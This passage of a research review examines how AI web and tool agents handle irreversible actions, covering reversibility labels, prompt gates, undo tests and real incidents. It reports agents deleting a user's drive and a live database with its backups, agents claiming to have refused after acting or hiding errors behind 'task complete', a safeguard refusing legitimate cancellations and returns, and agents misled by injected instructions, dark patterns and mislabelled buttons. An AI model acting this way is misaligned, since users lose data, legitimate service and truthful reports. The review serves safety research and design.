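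*Liability* gives the shop a reason to be truthful if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a shop keeps $20,000 a year by refusing refunds that its labels promised, and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. It still profits on average unless getting caught costs it more than $200,000. A penalty for false labels would also discourage honest shops from publishing any, because a shop with no label can't be fined for a wrong one. Liability would therefore work better with a default that puts shops without labels at a disadvantage.

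### Can a model judge reversibility from the page?

Without a label it can trust, the agent has to judge the action for itself. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested how well models do this. Trained annotators explored 193 websites for up to an hour each, looking for actions that change something. They and the researchers' reviewers produced a set of 4,939 actions in three tiers:

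- *Safe*: trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as typing a review without posting it.
- *Low risk*: minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
- *High risk*: significant or irreversible effects, which may involve other people, money or the law, such as sending an email.

The high-risk tier combines importance with irreversibility, as WebMCP's "consequential" label does, so it would include a refundable plane ticket. To avoid doing harm, the annotators carried out an action only when they couldn't judge its risk any other way. The labels therefore reflect people's expectations of a site more than its actual behavior.

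General-purpose models averaged under 60% accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, then among the strongest, identified fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions in each of the four test sets. Models that reasoned at length before answering were more accurate overall but tended to underestimate how risky the high-risk actions were. These models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

Zheng and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,982 of the labelled actions. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it detected rose from 20% to 76%. It detected only about two-thirds of them on social media and entertainment sites, which were not in the training data. A model that misses a quarter of high-risk actions is a poor basis for deciding when to skip prompts, but it could still help an agent decide when to add them.

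The models also raised false alarms. They rated steps midway through a passport application as high-risk, even though nothing happens until the applicant submits the form. They also rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, though clicking it didn't necessarily place an order. Zheng and colleagues attribute the second error to the models relying on the button's wording, which the site chooses.

### Watching what the browser sends

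*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses simple rules instead of a model's judgement. Its agent explores several possible paths through a website and goes back when one fails, so it must detect when going back is no longer possible. The rules treat a step as safe if it changes only the page in the browser, as scrolling does. Any step that changes stored data, such as a record on the server, counts as destructive, so even booking a fully refundable room is classed that way.

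Before acting, the agent treats pressing Enter or clicking a button as possibly destructive, unless the button has a harmless label such as "back" or "search". It treats links as generally safe. After acting, it checks the HTTP requests the browser sent. A GET request suggests nothing changed, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE suggest something did. This second check confirmed only about 37% of the steps flagged by the first. When the second check confirms that a step was destructive, the agent stops trying to return to earlier pages, which may no longer match the server's data, and starts exploring again from the current page.

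Both checks depend on the site using HTTP properly. Backpack's "delete" links, which Google's accelerator followed in 2005, would have passed the first check because they were links and the second because they sent GET requests. Even when the second check works, it comes too late to prevent the action.

With GPT-4o, the agent completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On a smaller set of 155 tasks, Dihan and colleagues added the system's features step by step:

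| Version of the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Explores several paths and can go back | 51.6% |
| Also detects destructive steps and returns to earlier pages faster | 51.6% |
| Also uses a new rule for choosing the next step | 58.7% |
| Also tries the way back in a second browser tab first | 60.0% |

Detecting destructive steps didn't raise the overall score until the agent also changed the order of its steps. The new rule favours safe steps early and postpones destructive ones, which fits Zhai and colleagues' advice to leave irreversible steps until late. But the rule also accounts for how promising each step looks and when to stop, so the postponement may not explain the whole gain. WebArena counts completed tasks, so an agent could score well while doing damage.

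Returning to an earlier page also doesn't undo what happened since. In *WebRollback*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) let an agent go back several steps at once by reopening an earlier web address. On 100 tasks on live websites, GPT-4o completed 43.5% with this ability and 38.5% without it. The researchers point out that payments and sent emails need separate handling. For example, reopening the shopping cart after paying doesn't cancel the order.

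### Learning from experience

An agent could also learn which actions it can take back by trying them. The technical disclosure *Computer Control by Agentic Systems with World Models of User Interfaces*, by Google researchers Hartmann and Carbune (2025), describes an agent that predicts its next action and whether that action is reversible. If it predicts that the action is reversible, it goes ahead; otherwise, it first checks that the action is correct. After acting, it stores what happened as a training example, and training penalises a wrong action more heavily if it was irreversible.

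The heavier penalty gives the agent a reason to be careful where care matters most. But some of the evidence arrives long after the action. A refund may take ten days, and a hotel's fee may appear only when the guest cancels, so a record made right after the booking would contain neither. Experience, like a label, can also go out of date. An agent that has cancelled at a shop 50 times without trouble will be wrong the first time the shop changes its policy.

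### Looking for the way back before acting

In POLAR, Kang and colleagues leave the decision to ordinary software. Before the agent takes an action, the software searches their hand-written list of inverse actions for a complete way to reverse that action. It ignores disputed entries and model-drafted entries that nobody has approved. An agent could treat websites' labels the same way and count a disputed label as missing.

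In tests on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, using six models, most of them small, POLAR raised the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and field. On the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shop tasks, five of the six did worse, including gpt-oss-120B, whose score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

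The shop results probably suffered because POLAR blocked actions that customers may legitimately have wanted. It blocked 150 attempts by gpt-oss-120B to return delivered items, the most for any one model and action. With the airline, it often refused to cancel reservations because it could find no way to restore them fully. But a customer who asks to cancel usually knows that the seat may be gone for good. A rule for when an agent may act without asking should make it ask in such cases, but the tested version of POLAR simply refused. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks for consent, but they had no reliable records for comparing its results.

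Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding inverses. In a separate test with one small model, Kang and colleagues removed so much of the list that POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full list. A weak model may do better when it is stopped from making changes. Kang and colleagues add that a task score doesn't directly measure prevented harm.

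### When the page itself misleads

A model that judges an action from the page has to rely on the site's own content. Zecchini reports that in one of Merj's tests, researchers gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked an agent to save a document. The agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs. Zecchini warns that agents' behaviour changed materially during the research, so the result applies to the version tested. Still, a developer could mislabel buttons in the same way by accident, and the site's owner might never find out, because the agent wouldn't report the error.

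Some sites mislead on purpose. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested agents on 700 tasks with dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. These steered agents to the designer's intended outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible, so better models may not solve the problem on their own.

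A more recent test found large differences between models. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs, but that Claude Opus never did. Some models can therefore resist at least an obvious trick, but whether it is safe to rely on a shop's label shouldn't depend on which model a user happens to have chosen.

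*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) added seven kinds of deception to web pages, including targeted advertisements and redirection to another site, and found that written instructions to beware of tricks were often not enough to prevent agents from failing.

The agent's own account can also be wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 leading models recognise when they shouldn't act. Some took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. This is a serious problem if the agent acts first and notifies the user afterwards, because a user who reads "I did not place the order" has no reason to cancel it. A confirmation email directly from the shop would reveal the mistake, unless the agent also manages the user's inbox.

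### Keeping the decision outside the model

Hostile text on a page can steer an agent, and Model Context Protocol notes that a tool's annotations don't make a model resist it. The model alone therefore shouldn't decide whether the agent can skip a prompt. Ordinary code can compare the price with the user's cap and the deadline with her minimum window, and text on the page can't change how it makes those comparisons. The inputs can still be false, so the code should also check where each one came from.

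One workable arrangement would let either the site or the model add a prompt, but let neither remove one alone. The code would skip a prompt only if the model didn't object and the label had support from a source that the page can't change, such as a legal right that covers the purchase, a recent audit, or signed terms from a shop with a good record. Suppose 5% of the supported labels are false and the model overlooks 24% of the false ones, which is the share of high-risk actions that the trained WebGuard model missed. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, a false label would get past both checks in 0.05 × 0.24 = 1.2% of cases. In practice the figure would be higher, because a shop that publishes a false label will usually put the same false claim on the page that the model reads.

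For the same reason, an approval prompt doesn't fully protect the user from a false label. If the agent asks her to approve a room with "free cancellation until Friday", she sees the hotel's claim and has no better way to check it than the agent had. The prompt could at least show where the claim came from, so she could tell a right under EU law from an unaudited shop's promise. According to Model Context Protocol, no MCP client yet shows a tool's annotations in its approval prompts.

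## How well does undo work when tested, and does the scheme save prompts?

Even an accurate label is useful only if the undo works and the agent asks its user less often as a result. In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi tested their five classes, R0 to R4, by comparing them with a reviewer's ratings and with MCP's hints, counting the prompts the classes would cause, and trying several common ways of undoing an action.

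### How reliable are the classes?

Their registry classifies 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, 333 of them (62%) as R0, meaning that they change nothing. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are R4 (irreversible) and only 49 are R1 (restorable) or R2 (compensable), the classes in which an agent might act without asking. The servers include tools for code, databases and payments, so the shares could be quite different for online shops.

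Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, including all those in R1 and R2, and rated all but two, which had too little evidence to rate.

| Class in the registry | Tools in the registry | Tools Sufi rated | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 34 | 30 |

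Overall, 75 of the 148 ratings matched. Mismatches were most common in R1 and R2, where only 6 of 47 tools kept their class and the other 41 moved to a stricter one. Fifteen of those 41 moved from R1 to R2, so an agent with a pre-approved budget might still use them without asking, but it would have to ask about the other 26.

The review was not independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and, for 139 of the 148 tools, approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Some proposals were wrong. One rated a browser search tool as changing nothing, although the tool can write its results to a file. A planned study with three reviewers did not take place. The match rate therefore doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, but it suggests that people will find R1 and R2 hard to apply consistently. The software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came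 from the same rules, so this shows only that it applies them as written.

To compare the registry with MCP's hints, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that deals with outside parties became R4. The rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. They could do this for 481 tools, and the resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 (24.5%). The hint-based class was stricter for 85 of these and more lenient for 33.

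For 61 tools, using the hints instead of the registry's ratings would change whether the agent prompts the user. It would add a prompt for 41 tools and remove one for 20. Ten of those 20 had a read-only hint, although the registry rates them irreversible. Some of the overall disagreement was inevitable because no combination of hints converts to R2, the rating for compensable tools, so all 13 of those tools in the comparison had to differ.

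### Did the gate save prompts?

Waghmare and Sufi next took records of 2,158 runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the actions at which different rules would have made the agent stop and ask the user. They did this without rerunning the agent or prompting any users. About half of the records come from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a phone company. The rest come from AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, office work and workplace chat, and plants malicious instructions in some of the material the agent reads. Of all the runs, 1,209 were benign and 949 had planted instructions.

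| Rule | Prompts in the benign runs | Attack actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before any action that writes data | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility gate | 1,904 | 29 |
| Reversibility gate, also saving copies of private files | 1,903 | 29 |
| Reversibility gate, treating web pages as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

The reversibility gate saved no prompts. It produced nine more prompts than the plain read/write rule, and both averaged about 1.6 per run. In the airline, shop and phone company runs, each rule produced 1,819 prompts.

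By default, the gate prompts for every action above R1, so it can prompt less often than the read/write rule only when an action changes something and still counts as R1. The customer-service runs apparently contained no such actions. Saving a copy beforehand can move an edit into R1, but only 15 of the 59 recorded additions to files met the conditions for this, and only one of those 15 was in a benign run.

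The gate did better on attacks. The planted instructions achieved their goal in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link the success to a particular action in 29 of them. The gate would have stopped the agent before all 29 of these actions, compared with 18 for the read/write rule. All 11 extra catches depend on treating the opening of a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read data. When Waghmare and Sufi counted opening a page as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 attacks, the same as the read/write rule, and asked four times fewer.

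The gain came from a precaution against data theft, not from knowing whether a user can undo a purchase. A read/write rule with the same precaution would presumably have caught the same 11. A stop prevents an attack only if the user then refuses, and the replay could not test whether users would.

The replay also set no pre-approved budget for compensable purchases, so it didn't test the version of the scheme that matters most for shopping. The airline and shop runs produced 1,108 of the gate's prompts. If a quarter of those had been for compensable actions within the user's budget, the total of 1,904 prompts would have fallen by 277, or about 15%. Nobody has measured the real share, which would require the fee and deadline for each action. Even with that information, we couldn't tell from old records whether a user would have noticed a mistake in time to cancel.

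So far, ranking actions by severity is the only rule in the table that greatly reduces prompts. It cut them by 43% compared with the read/write rule, but it missed 20 of the 29 attack actions.

### What an undo can destroy

The recovery tests give more useful results, because Waghmare and Sufi carried out each action, undid it and compared what was left. In the file tests, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases a colleague then edited it too. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four versions of the file, and the results were the same for all four.

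| What the colleague did | Restore the saved copy | Restore it only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | File left alone |

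Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text exactly, so a check that only compared the file with its earlier version would have passed every time, even when the restore erased the colleague's work. A database test had the same result. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table removed the row as well, leaving the database as it was at the start. The airline example in Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 paper avoids this error by subtracting one seat instead of writing back the old total.

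The safer methods check for later changes before undoing anything, but they sometimes have to leave the problem to a person. For example, if an agent had moved the dates of a shared holiday booking, then before restoring the old version it would need to check whether anyone had since added a guest. If someone had, the agent would still have to ask the user what to do.

In Git, a version control program, the documented undo restored everything that was measured after a normal commit, which saves a new version, but not after a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work. Git keeps temporary notes during a merge about what it is combining, and the undo restored the files but not those notes. A developer who then committed again could lose the record that the work came from two places. The registry lists this tool as R1, so that label needs a condition covering merges.

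Another weakness of the same command is that it removes the latest commit, whoever made it. When a contributor had committed after the agent, the command removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake in place. A website function that cancels "the last order" on a family account could cause the same problem, and requiring an order number would prevent it.

Closing a browser tab gave the most varied results. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tab and used the browser's own command to reopen it.

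| Type of page | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, every change saved on the computer | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | Full draft | First edit only |
| Rich text editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing |

Opening the page from its address, instead of reopening the closed tab, lost every unsaved draft in all three browsers. The differences between browsers may be partly due to the test setup, since Safari ran in a normal window and the other two ran without one. Still, an agent calls the same "close tab" function in every case. The registry puts that function in R3 and the reviewer chose R4, but closing the tab loses nothing on a page that saves every change.

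The researchers ran all of these tests on a local computer, using small, made-up examples picked to probe particular claims. None involved a shop, an airline or a payment. The tests show specific ways an undo can fail, but not how often undo works on real websites.

### Mistakes that leave nothing to undo

Reports of real incidents fill part of this gap. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 cases from two public databases of AI failures, involving systems that ranged from chatbots to agents that act on their own. In 42 of the cases, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get a proper remedy. The databases contain only what journalists and others chose to report, so these counts don't show how common each failure is.

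In one case, an agent exploring what a booking system's functions could do removed another member from a waitlist. When the user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. That member had never dealt with the agent or its user. Even if the agent had added the name again, other people might have moved up by then.

In other cases the agent destroyed the means of recovery along with the data. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing the cache of one project when it deleted a whole section of the user's drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues conclude that undo depends on what the action leaves intact, so designers have to provide for it when they decide what the agent may do, because an interface can't add it later. For example,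 an agent that may delete files should have access only to a delete command that uses the recycle bin.

Undo cannot reverse a disclosure, even when every record is still in place. At a financial services firm, someone disguised a request as routine administration and got an agent to export 45,000 customer records. The system logged the export only after the data had left.

People seem to feel this difference. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Emailing a professor led to the sharpest drop in trust, to 3.10 out of 5, and the strongest wish for the agent to ask first, at 4.65. Checking files for a final assignment had higher stakes but did not get the same reaction. The researchers suggest that irreversibility combined with visibility to others matters more than stakes alone. But the email was the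 only task in which the agent sent something to another person, so the study can't separate the effects of irreversibility, visibility and the awkwardness of writing to a professor.

The students also regretted actions they hadn't authorised, even when they were happy with the output, and an undo button would not fully address that complaint.

None of these tests or incidents involved a fixed cancellation deadline such as a hotel's. The nearest evidence on expired windows is in *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), which traces 30 records of agents making mistakes in simulated applications step by step. In nine cases, the exact point at which repair became impossible could be identified, and it was always the mistaken action itself. Fourteen other mistakes were still repairable at the end of the run. A cancellation window helps with mistakes like these fourteen, but only asking first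 or blocking the action could have helped with the nine.

### Do users notice in time?

Being able to cancel doesn't help a user who never notices the mistake. In 152 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, nobody caught the error before it affected later steps or other people.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent from Microsoft. One task, putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. In that attempt, the participant also added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read in the agent's log that three items had been added and believed it, but the cart held only two. A harder task, working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ended with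 a wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts.

The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A tidy summary of a purchase could have the same effect. The shop's own record of the order would at least have exposed the missing item in the cart.

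*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, this one on programming, that measured how often people catch errors without being alerted to them. In it, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code that passed the basic checks. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

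Participants' vigilance seemed to fade quickly. They resolved the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the previous task had failed visibly, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The samples are small, but they suggest that users who have just cancelled a wrong order will read the next notice carefully and perhaps be less careful with the one after it.

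The illustrative spending rule assumed that users notice 80% of mistakes in time. If they noticed fewer than about 69%, the rule would have the agent ask even about a $40 order. Spotting a black lamp instead of a white one is much easier than spotting a fault in code, so 39% is not an estimate for shopping. But the 80% isn't based on any measurement. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recorded how many mistakes people catch before the cancellation window closes when their agents buy or book without asking.

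People may be least likely to notice the most serious agent mistakes. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 73 experienced users rated written examples of agent failures. They tended to expect more serious types of failure to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across 23 types). They rated taking a consequential action without asking as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, many of which the participants had never experienced. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice.

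Users step in when they watch a web agent work. According to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), some people realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing the wrong one. Others stopped the agent in advance to avoid mistakes they couldn't recover from. Users can't do either if they are asleep while the agent shops.

Field data on people reversing agents' work comes almost entirely from programming, where reversing it is easy. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 real sessions with coding agents. Users kept 59.4% of the agents' code in the versions they saved, and deleted 29.8% of it. This shows that people will throw away an agent's work when doing so is easy. But they may have deleted some of it because they changed their minds, and unsaved code has not yet affected anybody else.

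*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which partly overlaps with this data, examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. About 90% took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. The logs showed a resolution in only 9.33% of the episodes, and in 91.49% of those resolved episodes the user had to correct the agent explicitly. Some of the other mistakes may have been fixed too, because developers often fix code themselves without telling the agent. The study starts from complaints, so it can't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

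### Can agents repair their own mistakes?

If users often miss errors, an agent that caught and reversed its own could act much more safely without asking first. Dokme and colleagues tested whether 12 models could do this. They took 129 real mistakes that agents had made in simulated tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had each model continue from just after the mistake. A recovery counted as complete only if the model corrected the error, left everything else intact and finished the task. In tasks with a simulated user, the model also had to tell the user about the error.

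The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, managed this in 16% of its runs without help. The figure across all the models was 2%, and it didn't change when the researchers told the models that an earlier action was wrong, or which one. The models did better with a repair plan that described what the action had changed, how to reverse it if there was a known way, and when to involve the user. With a plan, they corrected the error in 11% of runs and recovered completely in 5%. GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely in 27%.

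Such a plan resembles the inverse action that a website would declare, so the result is some evidence that declaring it would help. But the model also learned from the plan that it was dealing with a mistake, which a shop could not know. The errors behind the low rates include 15 that nobody could have fixed and 57 for which the researchers found no fix. In the phone, banking and application tasks where the researchers had shown that a fix existed, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight and the other two came from OpenAI, so other companies' leading models might do better or worse.

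Most models also rarely reported the error to the user. In the phone and banking tasks, GPT-6.1-sol reported it in 74% of its runs without a plan, but no other model did so in more than 6%. In another set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's success check still contained the original error, in some cases a duplicate payment. A user who saw only "task complete" would have no reason to look for the error.

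The errors in this test are harder to detect than those in many others. *UndoBench* (2026), for example, uses 36 workflows and 36 faults to measure an agent's ability to recover separately from its ability to do a task. According to Dokme and colleagues, its faults are missing acknowledgements after an action, which alert the agent that something is wrong. In this test, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong line gets a success message instead.

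Agents may be better at restoring an earlier state than at deciding to do so. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, found that agents operating a desktop computer rarely went back to an earlier state on their own after a mistake. When given that state as an explicit goal, the agents succeeded more than ten times as often. Poor attempts at recovery could also make the task go worse. To judge success, the researchers compared screens and also replayed the remaining steps of the task, because a hidden setting can differ even when the screens look the same. An agent that cancels an order should likewise check the order's status rather than rely on the page looking as it did before.

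A repair can also require a decision from the user. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that how people want an agent to recover from harm depends on the context. Dokme and colleagues let their models fix an error and tell the user afterwards, since the fix only restored what the user had before. That is reasonable for a phone setting. But if an agent has bought concert tickets for the wrong night, cancelling them might leave the user with none, and she might prefer to keep them and change her plans. The agent would then have to ask her before cancelling, even though it had not asked before buying.
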